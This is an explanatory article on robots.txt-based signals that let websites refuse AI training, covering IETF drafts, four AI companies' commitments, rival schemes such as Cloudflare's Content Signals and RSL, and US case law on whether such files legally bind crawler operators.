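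The draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the uses that a site can allow or refuse. Version 06 dates from April 2026 and expires on 30 October. An earlier version defined AI training as any use of machine learning that creates or improves a model for an AI system. Taken literally, that covers a spam filter or the model a search engine uses to rank results. The October signal relies on a narrower definition, which Kessler gives as using an asset, such as a web page, to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. An owner who refuses training in this sense has not objected to ranking or classification, or to a chatbot that looks up the page to answer a question.

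The attachment draft, by Illyes and Thomson, explains how to connect a preference to a page. A site can send it in an HTTP header, a line of information that accompanies the page, or put it in robots.txt on a new kind of line called Content-Usage. A publisher might write:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

Crawlers may fetch everything outside the folder /drafts/. The owner accepts training on pages under /press/ but refuses it for the other pages that crawlers may fetch. No training preference applies to /drafts/, because a crawler that follows the file will not have a copy of those pages. The preference in force when a crawler fetches a page applies to that copy, so a refusal added later does not cover existing copies. The refusal takes effect for a page only after the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page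 again.

Internet-Drafts last six months at most, and the latest version of the attachment draft expired on 1 May 2026. The group had not renewed it by 22 August, when Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026) found no deployments beyond the authors' own demonstrations. Expiry doesn't mean the group has rejected the draft, and Cooper still listed it among the adopted documents in November.

The group has come close to agreeing on training and, after a more heated argument, on search. Cooper reports that it still disagrees about a broader category that participants have called "AI use", "inference" and "grounding". One difficulty is that search engines use AI models to rank pages, so refusing all AI use could remove a page from ordinary search results. The group could instead define search by what the user sees, such as links and exact excerpts, but it would then have to decide how to treat a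 results page that opens with an AI-generated summary. Many publishers want to control these summaries more than any other use, because a reader who gets the answer there may never visit the site.

Some people would prefer the IETF not to do this work at all. Noble (2026), in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, argues that some companies are trying to build their business models into internet standards. Noble is concerned about journalists, researchers and archives, who also depend on automated access to public pages.

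### How Kelley's signal works

While the group was still arguing, Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, submitted his own draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF, and Cooper notes that people submit more than 1,000 a year. According to its IETF page, Kelley's draft has "no formal standing" in the standards process. The working group may adopt it, merge it into the attachment draft or take no action on it.

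Kelley's central idea is to write an ordinary robots.txt group in which the User-Agent line names a use instead of a crawler. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Paths work as they do for a crawler: the rule with the longest matching path applies. The owner has therefore refused training on a page at /articles/budget but not on one at /press-kit/logo. Allow also has a stronger meaning here than usual, because according to the draft, the group expresses "a preference in favor" of training on the press kit.

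Kelley's signal is a name on a User-Agent line, whereas Illyes and Thomson used a new kind of line. According to Sasson, Google's robots.txt parser, the software that interprets the file, discards lines it does not recognise. But parsers are already built to skip groups with unfamiliar User-Agent names. Cooper considers this the main advantage of Kelley's approach, since many existing crawlers can already read the format, although a company still has to program its systems to look for the name and act on it. The double underscore is a precaution against parsers that match names loosely and might otherwise match the signal to a crawler's name.

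In one respect the token does not behave like a crawler. A crawler that finds no group with its own name follows the wildcard group. Under Kelley's draft, a wildcard group never applies to the training token. Consider a site with this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

A site owner who uses a wildcard group in robots.txt to ask every crawler to stay away from every page has still expressed no preference about training. A company that already holds the pages, or gets them from somebody else, would find no refusal of training in the file. To refuse, the owner has to add a group for the training token. The rule also protects owners, because a wildcard group that lets every crawler in does not count as consent to training.

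A file with no group for the token expresses no preference. Kelley told the working group that this was true of every robots.txt file published so far. Existing groups for GPTBot or Google-Extended still apply to the company concerned but do not count as a refusal under the shared signal. According to *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026), the draft also lets private agreements override the signal, so a publisher that has sold a company the right to train on its archive can still refuse everyone else.

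### What each company announced

The four companies adopted the same token but not the same policy.

| Company | Wording | Start | Effect on grounding | Older controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Has begun recognizing"; "will honor" | Rollout began by 30 October 2026; no completion date | None stated | A rule naming ClaudeBot takes priority |
| Google | "Plans to interpret"; "aim to support" | Early 2027 | Also refuses grounding in Gemini Apps and Google's cloud service | A rule naming Google-Extended takes priority |
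| Microsoft | Will honor | 1 February 2027 | None; owners set grounding separately | NoArchive and NoCache lose their AI meaning on 1 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | "Will honor"; "aim to implement" | "In the coming months" | None stated | Existing crawler controls stay |

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the company applies the signal to "foundational generative AI training". OpenAI keeps its existing crawler controls but has not explained what happens if they conflict with the shared signal. For example, a robots.txt file could refuse training through the shared token while an older group in the same file admits GPTBot everywhere. Sasson found no answer for this case in OpenAI's post or its crawler documentation, and advises site owners to keep the shared signal and the crawler rules consistent.

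Anthropic says that if a file names ClaudeBot, it follows that rule "even if your general setting says something different". This could surprise an owner who wrote a ClaudeBot group years ago only to block one folder. Read literally, Anthropic's page means the company would follow that group for the rest of the site too and disregard a new shared refusal. The safe course is to add the refusal to the ClaudeBot group as well.

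Google's version has the widest effect. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, explained it in a post that Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes at length. If a site refuses training through the shared token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to act as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. That token covers grounding as well as training, so an owner who asked only for no training may also disappear from Gemini answers that draw on web pages. Phillips and Kessler both note that an explicit Google-Extended rule avoids this:

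```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-Agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

Allowing Google-Extended keeps the site eligible for grounding, but it also permits Google to train on the pages, which neither spells out. The owner has refused training only to the other companies. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding. Owners control AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features in Google Search, separately, through rules for Googlebot and a setting in Search Console, Google's service for site owners.

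Microsoft separated training from grounding. Site owners can refuse training through the shared token, or for a single page through a tag or HTTP header, which overrides robots.txt for that page. Grounding has its own page-level preference with three values. Allow is the default, Disallow opts the page out, and DisallowExtended keeps the page available to Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but not to the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Neither preference affects whether Bing lists the page in its ordinary results.

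Microsoft will also retire two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, on 1 March 2027. It had accepted them since 2023 as ways to limit AI use. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the date as 1 February, probably by confusing two dates in Microsoft's timeline. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft starts to honor the new preferences on 1 February and gives site owners until 1 March to replace the old tags. Some sites could lose the old protection earlier, because once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on every page of that site. An owner who converts only a few pages in February therefore removes the protection from the rest.

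Reports also differ on whether Anthropic's support is live. Rijo wrote on 31 October that no company had said it was reading the signal yet, and Sasson wrote the next day that Anthropic had announced nothing. Both cite Kelley's message to the working group that Anthropic had "already started implementing support". Anthropic's own help page goes further, stating that as of 30 October the company "has begun recognizing" the signal and is extending support across its services "over time and globally". Support is therefore partly live, but Anthropic does not list the services that already follow the signal, so an owner cannot tell whether a refusal written today will affect a particular one.

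Meta has not committed to the signal. In a post on X that Abu-Fadel reports, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone strongly supported letting publishers state how they want others to use their work, but he did not commit Meta to following those preferences. Sasson's publication, Technical SEO News, also reported that new Meta terms, effective on the day of the four announcements, give Meta rights to crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products.

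### "Will honor" and "voluntary effort"

OpenAI writes that it "will honor" the signal and, in the next sentence, calls this a "voluntary effort". The two phrases are compatible. People make most promises voluntarily, and someone who volunteers to drive a friend to hospital still lets the friend down by not turning up. "Voluntary" means that nobody forced OpenAI to adopt the signal. A lawyer for the company might add that the word also shows OpenAI was unwilling to take on a legal duty, but it is a rather weak disclaimer and doesn't change the ordinary meaning of "will honor".

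That meaning goes further than OpenAI's crawler page, which only implied that the company would not train on pages closed to GPTBot. Honoring a preference against training can only mean not training on the content, so OpenAI has now said what it will do. It also says its existing controls "will continue to apply and be respected", which slightly strengthens the older GPTBot assurance.

OpenAI is much less definite about timing. It aims to implement the signal in the coming months and will publish details later. It can miss that aim without breaking a promise, as it did when it missed its goal of releasing Media Manager by 2025. OpenAI also writes that it will keep adapting its practices as the standards discussions evolve. If it dropped the signal, publishers could fairly accuse it of going back on its word, but if it just stayed silent, it would be hard to say when the delay had become a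 broken commitment.

Google has committed itself to less. "Plans", "aim" and "intends" describe only intentions, so if Google was sincere in October, it could abandon the plan in January without having said anything false. Its statement to Schwartz does mention a "shared commitment", but that commitment is "to foster an open, creator-first web ecosystem", and no site owner could show that Google had broken it. Google's commitment should become stronger once support goes live, because Google already assures owners that it respects their choices about how it uses content, and that assurance would then presumably cover choices made through the shared token.

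Microsoft's announcement can most plausibly be called a commitment, largely because Microsoft tells owners to replace tags that work today with preferences that will work from February. An owner who does so gives up an existing protection because Microsoft has offered a new one. In T. M. Scanlon's terms, Microsoft has deliberately led people to rely on it and knows that they want assurance. If Microsoft missed the February date but disregarded the old tags, it could not fairly answer that the scheme was voluntary.

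Microsoft has also given four months' notice that it will retire the tags, but only owners who follow news about Bing are likely to see it. According to Sasson, pages without a new preference on 1 March default to allowing grounding until Microsoft crawls them again. From 15 December, owners who still use the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, but it runs out on 30 September 2027. An owner who added NoArchive in 2023 and has not revisited the setting since will lose its protection.

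Anthropic's "has begun recognizing" is a representation about the present, so it is already true or false, while "will honor" adds a commitment about the future. But Anthropic gives no timetable for the rollout, so an owner who discovered that an Anthropic service had ignored the signal could not know whether the company had broken its word or had not yet extended the rollout to that service.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its announcement what the signal means for pages it has already collected. Under the attachment draft, the file in force when a page is fetched applies to that copy. If the companies follow this rule, a refusal published today will not affect a copy made last year, and "will honor" would apply only to future crawls.

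### The case for the signal and the case against

The companies mainly argue that the signal saves work. OpenAI points out that owners previously had to identify individual crawlers and write rules for each provider. Google adds that publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for an industry-wide control. It also says owners can start using the working group's definition of training while talks on the rest of the vocabulary continue. Google describes the signal as consistent with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to follow machine-readable preferences. Owners can still choose company by company if they prefer.

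Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers concerned with standards, called the companies' joint backing of a draft that the IETF had not finished reviewing "the antithesis" of the standards process, according to Abu-Fadel. Cooper is less severe but sees the same risk, that four companies of this size could make the token the normal way to refuse training whatever the working group decides. The complaint about who gets to set the terms is fair, but robots.txt itself spread this way, through an agreement among the people who ran the robots, and did not become a standard for 28 years. A better draft would also do little for an owner who wants to refuse training this winter if no crawlers follow it.

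Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out, but under the draft's wording, the absence of a signal means no preference either way. In practice, Springer is probably right, because nothing in the announcements suggests that the companies will stop training on sites without a signal, and many owners never edit robots.txt. Any other opt-out, including the working group's own drafts, would have the same effect.

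Cooper's more substantial criticism is about what the companies left out. Google and Microsoft together serve almost the whole web search market, and Kelley could have used the working group's provisional definition of search just as he used its definition of training. A second token would have let an owner allow search and refuse training in a few lines. The new signal also doesn't cover AI answers that draw on a publisher's pages when a user asks a question. Many publishers fear losing readers more than they fear training, which was the easier question for the companies to agree on. Cooper observes that the industry's attention has shifted to uses like these answers, but only Microsoft has added a separate control for them.

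Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl's archives. OpenAI's wording could be broad enough to cover such copies, since honoring a preference about use should not depend on who fetched the page, but the company has not said so explicitly. Bannister still thought the token was worth having as "one other arrow", one of about a thousand things a publisher needs to do.

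Owners will have trouble finding out who is right. ScalePost, a firm that measures AI traffic, tracked more than 50 publisher properties and counted roughly a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days. Of these, 0.15% were for robots.txt, which is about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property, and one reading of the file can cover thousands of pages. The crawlers evidently check the file often enough to find a new signal, but publishers have no comparable figures on what the companies do with the pages afterwards.

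### Writing terms into the file

Kelley's draft lets an owner state a wish in a few words and leaves the response to the companies. Two other designs are meant to give the owner's words legal force in themselves.

Cloudflare (2025), which delivers and protects traffic for millions of websites, introduced its Content Signals Policy in September 2025. It defines three signals. "Search" covers building an index and showing links and short excerpts, "ai-input" covers feeding content into a model, for instance for grounding, and "ai-train" covers training and fine-tuning. An owner who accepts search, refuses training and takes no position on AI input would write:

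```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The owner can therefore make the distinction that Cooper found missing from the October signal. Unlike Kelley's token, the line can go in a wildcard group. Cloudflare said it would add these settings to the robots.txt files it already managed for customers, but would leave out "ai-input" because it did not want to guess their preferences.

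A passage of legal text, written as comments, appears above the signals. It begins, "As a condition of accessing this website, you agree to abide by" the signals that follow, and it declares any restriction to be a reservation of rights under European copyright law. Under one oddly narrow clause, a visitor "may not collect content for the corresponding use" if a signal is set to "no". A company that collected a page for search and later decided to train on it could argue that it had never collected the page for training. Kelley's signal avoids this gap because it applies to the use itself.

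A group backed by Reddit, Yahoo and several publishers launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. Unlike Kelley's token, which only lets an owner allow or refuse use, RSL also lets the owner charge for it. The owner adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a separate machine-readable licence. In that licence, the owner can allow some uses, refuse others, and ask for credit, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI system draws on the content for an answer. An associated organisation, the RSL Collective, is meant to negotiate on behalf of many sites at once, much as collecting societies do for musicians.

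Neither design can create a duty by itself. If a shopkeeper puts up a sign demanding £5 from everyone who walks past, they owe nothing, however clear the sign is. The demand is binding only if something else makes it so, such as an agreement by the person it addresses, a right the shopkeeper already has, or a law that attaches consequences to it.

Cloudflare's opening sentence relies on agreement. One objection is that no one at the AI company has agreed to anything. A program fetched the file, and programs skip comments, as Cloudflare explains in the same announcement. A crawler also has to fetch robots.txt before it can learn the condition. However, a crawler that follows the standard reads robots.txt before requesting any other page, whereas few people who visit a website open its terms of use. A large AI company can also hardly claim never to have heard of a policy that Cloudflare publicised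 and placed on millions of domains. These points show that the company had notice of the terms, but a company can know about an offer without accepting it.

An RSL licence relies mainly on copyright. A licence is permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. If training on an article would infringe copyright, a company can avoid infringement by following the RSL terms, including paying any price they set. It can ignore the offer if the law already allows the training. A site also cannot license rights it does not hold, such as the copyright in other people's photographs that it merely hosts.

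Cloudflare's reservation of rights comes closest to imposing a duty simply by being stated, but only because European Union law gives a rightholder's reservation that effect. The IETF group avoided claiming that power for its own work. A 2025 working copy of its vocabulary stated that expressing a preference is "without prejudice to applicable laws", including the exceptions to copyright.

A company can also give a signal force by committing to honor it. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so in writing for Kelley's token, the plainest of the three designs, which contains no legal language. Neither company mentions Cloudflare's signals or RSL on the pages where it makes this commitment. Cloudflare acknowledges that some companies "might simply ignore" its signals and advises site owners to combine them with network blocks.

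One participant on the working group's mailing list opposed giving robots.txt legal force. In a message titled *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, the participant described a robots.txt exclusion on a Library of Congress website that held public domain material. The exclusion was not the library's policy, and a deputy librarian tried to have it removed but could not. The participant wrote that technical staff often add such lines to deal with a temporary problem and never take them out.

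## Whether a robots.txt file binds a crawler's operator under United States law

No federal statute tells a crawler's operator to obey robots.txt. A site owner suing over an ignored file therefore has to rely on a law made for another purpose, such as those against hacking and DVD piracy. Few have tried. In December 2025, the law professor Eric Goldman searched the legal database Westlaw and found only 17 cases that mentioned robots.txt or robot exclusion. In his blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, he concludes that "we still don't know if they are legally effective instructions".

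Many of the existing rulings came early in a lawsuit, on a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Such a ruling can settle what the law requires without establishing what any crawler did.

### Circumventing an access control

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure effectively controls access if, in the ordinary course of its operation, a person must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password is one example. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without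 the owner's authority.

The theory appeals to publishers because section 1201 prohibits the bypassing itself. A publisher that won on this ground might not have to argue over whether AI training is fair use, although courts disagree about how closely the bypassing must be connected to copyright infringement.

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and IGN, brought the main test case. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, kept scraping its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. OpenAI disputes this. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), OpenAI suggested that some of the visits Ziff Davis had charted might have been GPTBot reading the robots.txt files. But OpenAI mainly argued that the files only state an owner's preferences, and it noted that Mashable itself had called robots.txt a "suggestion rather than a hard rule".

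On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman, who reproduces the main passages, no court had previously ruled on the point in AI copyright litigation. Stein compared a robots.txt file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not effectively control access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore robots.txt and get a page with an ordinary request, just as someone can ignore the sign and cross the lawn without a key. Stein also reasoned that disregarding even a perfectly clear instruction is not "circumvention".

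Ziff Davis then tried to improve its complaint by adding allegations that robots.txt is a universal standard and that reputable operators set their crawlers to comply by default. It also alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use the file, but later reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it after employees found that compliance hindered their work.

Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to allow Ziff Davis's revised claim because it would fail too. Even on Ziff Davis's account, a robots.txt file stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker has chosen to obey it. Many makers do, by industry custom, but a crawler whose maker has not can reach the page without anything from the site owner. The allegation that OpenAI encouraged owners to rely on the file might matter more to a claim based on OpenAI's own statements,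 but Ziff Davis was trying to prove that a barrier existed.

An earlier court had accepted that a robots.txt file was an access control on the facts of the case. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a company sued a law firm that had looked up old versions of the company's website in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The Archive checked a site's current robots.txt file and, if the file excluded its crawler, hid the old copies from the public. The company had added such a file, but the Archive's servers malfunctioned and showed the firm the pages anyway. Although the federal judge in Pennsylvania treated the file as an access control, the firm won on the circumvention claim because it had used the Archive in the normal way and had not circumvented anything.

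The two cases are more consistent than their results suggest. The Archive had programmed its servers to enforce robots.txt against its users, so the law firm faced a barrier that someone else controlled, while the only restraint on GPTBot was its own programming. Ziff Davis's allegation about the reconfiguration makes the cases slightly more alike, since OpenAI would have removed a restraint that once worked. But that restraint would have been part of OpenAI's own program, and the websites would have been just as open to every other visitor.

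*Agfa Monotype v. Adobe* (2005), which OpenAI cited, is closer to the facts of *Ziff Davis*. Font files contained a setting that indicated whether other software could embed the font in a document. A federal court in Illinois held that the setting did not control access, because software could read the font regardless of the setting. Like a Disallow line, it worked only on programs whose makers chose to respect it.

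Companies have had more success with circumvention claims over systems that test each visitor. SerpApi sends automated searches to Google while posing as ordinary users, and sells the results. Google tries to block such programs with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and checks that run in the background to tell people from machines. Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity for getting Reddit posts from Google's results this way. On 31 July 2026, a court in the same district as Stein's allowed the main circumvention claims to proceed, according to internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*.

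The court rejected SerpApi and Perplexity's argument that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that anyone can read in a browser. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens the front door for residents but not for other visitors. Unlike SearchGuard, robots.txt does not stop a program that ignores it from getting the page. In a case like Reddit's, robots.txt can still help to show that the scraper knew it was unwelcome, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* points out.

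Google's lawsuit against SerpApi has so far failed for a different reason. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, accepted that fake browsers, rotating IP addresses and CAPTCHA-solving can amount to circumvention, according to *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (Novaknown, 2026). But the circumvented barrier, here Google's SearchGuard, must protect copyrighted works and operate with their owners' authority. On 20 July 2026 she permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results, which are not copyrighted works. On 9 November she dismissed the rest because Google had not shown that the owners of the licensed material in its results had authorised SearchGuard. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that she gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint.

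The two courts even disagreed about the arrangement between Reddit and Google. In New York, Reddit described its user agreement and its contract with Google in enough detail to make the authorisation plausible, but in California, Google relied on its licence from Reddit and lost. A newspaper that puts its own articles behind a bot filter should be able to show authorisation easily, since it owns the copyright and chose the filter, but a forum that hosts other people's writing may need to show that its users gave it that authority.

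The New York court dismissed one of Reddit's claims, brought under section 1201(b), which covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights after someone has gained access. SearchGuard blocks programs from getting a page but does not control what they do with it once they have it. The shared training signal addresses that later use, but it would probably fail under section 1201(b) too, because it depends on the company choosing to comply.

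Judges have a reason to be careful about extending the statute, because damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Novaknown reports that SerpApi multiplied the minimum by Google's own count of its queries and arrived at $7.06 trillion. If ignoring a Disallow line counted as circumvention, an operator might owe at least $200 for every page its crawler fetched, even from a site whose robots.txt file had only two lines.

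### Unauthorised access and trespass

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what a company suing under it has to show:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorization, or beyond the access it was authorised to have.
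3. It thereby obtained information.
4. The information came from a protected computer, a term that in practice covers almost any machine connected to the internet.
5. The access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

For a crawler on a public website, the second element is the hardest to apply. In a related case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper reason, because he was allowed to use the database. It described the test as whether a "gate" lets a person into a part of the system or keeps them out, but left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

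A site owner could argue that a Disallow line is a closed gate. Goldman thinks Stein's ruling "casts a little doubt" on that argument because it compares the file to a sign on a lawn, and he says a scraper would do well to cite the ruling. But Stein was interpreting a different statute, so his ruling does not settle the argument.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is a more serious obstacle. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn prohibited this kind of access in its robots.txt file, sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop, and used technical measures to block it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reconsidered the case in light of *Van Buren* and again sided with hiQ. It held that taking data from a website open to the general public is probably not access "without authorization". Since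 the letter and technical blocks did not change that, robots.txt alone is unlikely to.

The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court makes before trial, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit need not follow it. The appeals court also noted that companies in LinkedIn's position might have other claims, such as breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass. LinkedIn won on its contract claim later that year, when the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

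In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the same appeals court considered who is accessing a site when an AI system acts for a user. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's password-protected account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests, which would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

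The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The court relied heavily on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues in the trial court.

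An AI company whose own servers fetch a page at a user's request is in a weaker position than Perplexity was in the Ninth Circuit case, and a company running a training crawler has no user to whom it could attribute the access. The judges said they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and they left contract and tort claims open.

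In comments published with McCarthy's article, Goldman describes the policy problem behind these cases. Amazon had made its wishes completely clear, and server operators need legal support to repel hostile visitors. But if every stated wish had legal force, people could be liable simply for not researching the rules of each site they visited, and some owners would claim more control than they should have. Robots.txt makes the problem acute because writing a rule takes the owner almost no effort.

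Trespass to chattels, an old common-law claim for interference with someone's movable property, fits crawlers somewhat better. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a company that compared online auctions was sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. eBay had a robots.txt file, told Bidder's Edge to stop and blocked its addresses, but Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by using other computers. A federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. Its requests were a small share of eBay's traffic, but the judge worried about what would happen if other companies did the same.

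Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court ruled that this kind of trespass requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system. Intel lost because a former employee's critical emails to thousands of its staff had not slowed or damaged its computers. After *Hamidi*, a robots.txt rule can help show that a crawler had no consent, but the site's owner also needs evidence of an overloaded server or similar harm. A large AI crawler may well cause such harm to a small site, but one that fetches a few hundred pages overnight probably does not, even if robots.txt disallowed every page.

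Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, regard trespass as too narrow for this reason and propose negligence instead. Under their proposal, courts would recognise that crawler operators owe websites a duty of care, which ignoring robots.txt could breach. This would cover less tangible harms, but judges would have to create a new duty, and American courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely economic losses.

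### Contract formed by the site's notice

A person can accept a contract without signing or clicking anything. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the web services company Verio used a robot to collect the contact details of people who had just registered domain names with Register.com. Each search result came with a notice restricting the use of the data for marketing. Verio admitted that it knew about the terms but said it had never agreed to them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that someone who takes a benefit while knowing its conditions accepts them. The judges compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a fruit stand every day and sees the price sign only after biting into the first one. That visitor might have an excuse the first time, but not on later visits.

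Chang and He argue that robots.txt probably creates a contract. The site's owner makes an offer by publishing the file, and the operator accepts by sending a crawler to read it and then fetch the site's content. Each side must also get something of value, and Chang and He point to the visitors that crawlers can bring to the site and the value of the content to the operator. To answer the objection that no human read the file, they cite a Canadian case, *Century 21 v. Rogers* (2011), for the principle that a company cannot avoid liability for an act by automating it.

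The argument about automation is sound, but the claim that the file is an offer is much weaker. Register.com gave Verio data on certain terms, whereas a site owner who writes a Disallow line gives the operator nothing. An operator that fetches the page anyway seems to be rejecting the owner's terms. A court could read the whole file as an offer of the open pages in return for staying out of the closed ones. That reading does not work when an owner closes the entire site, which is the clearest refusal, because the owner then offers no pages.

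The official robots.txt standard also weakens the argument that the file creates a contract. The standard only requests compliance, so an operator that knows this has little reason to think it is making a bargain. Chang and He find a benefit in extra visitors, but that benefit is much harder to see with training crawlers, which do not send visitors.

An owner has a better chance with written terms of service that prohibit scraping or AI training. The usual difficulty is showing that the crawler's operator agreed to them. Many sites use browsewrap, which means terms linked at the bottom of the page that supposedly bind anyone who uses the site. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that courts have been highly sceptical of such terms, especially when a business tries to enforce them against consumers. A sophisticated AI company that knew about the terms may have a harder time avoiding them. Cloudflare and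 some owners, including the New York Times, put their terms in the comments of the robots.txt file, but a letter to the company's lawyers would be better proof that it knew about them.

Even with notice and assent, the owner may lose because of copyright preemption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that concern the kinds of work copyright covers and assert rights equivalent to a copyright owner's. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on this ground because its underlying complaint was that OpenAI had copied its articles. Reddit lost its unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against SerpApi and Perplexity for the same reason. But in Reddit's separate case against Anthropic, which rests partly on Anthropic's public statements, a court held that copyright law did not preempt an unfair competition claim, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic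 PBC* (2026) reports.

Courts disagree about whether copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that it generally does not, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying song lyrics.

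In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup in California took the objection further when he dismissed X's complaint against a company that scrapes public posts and sells the data. X's users own the copyright in their posts and X has only a licence, yet X was trying to use its terms to decide who could copy them. Alsup reasoned that this would amount to a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress created. For example, X could prohibit copying that the law permits as fair use.

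A robots.txt contract is particularly vulnerable to this reasoning. If every operator whose crawler visits a site automatically becomes a party, the contract binds practically everyone who might copy the pages, much as copyright does, and *ProCD*'s distinction is much weaker. The type of restriction also matters, because a limit on how many requests a crawler may send protects the server, which copyright law does not do, while a ban on training is much closer to a ban on copying.

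### Copyright, implied licences and fair use

Under copyright law, anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes unless an exception applies, whether or not the site has a robots.txt file. The file matters mainly as evidence of whether the owner gave permission, and crawler operators were the first to rely on it.

In *Field v. Google* (2006), the writer Blake Field sued Google for showing stored copies of his works through the "Cached" links in its search results. Field knew that Google would make these copies unless he added a tag telling it not to, but he left the tag out and wrote a robots.txt file that allowed all crawlers. A federal court in Nevada held that he had given Google an implied licence, meaning permission inferred from his conduct. The court also found that the cached copies were fair use.

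*Parker v. Yahoo* (2008) followed similar reasoning. The court found an implied licence because Gordon Roy Parker knew how to keep search engines from storing copies of his pages and had not done so. But it accepted that he might have revoked the licence by suing. If a lawsuit can revoke an implied licence, a new Disallow line addressed to a particular crawler presumably can too, at least for later copying.

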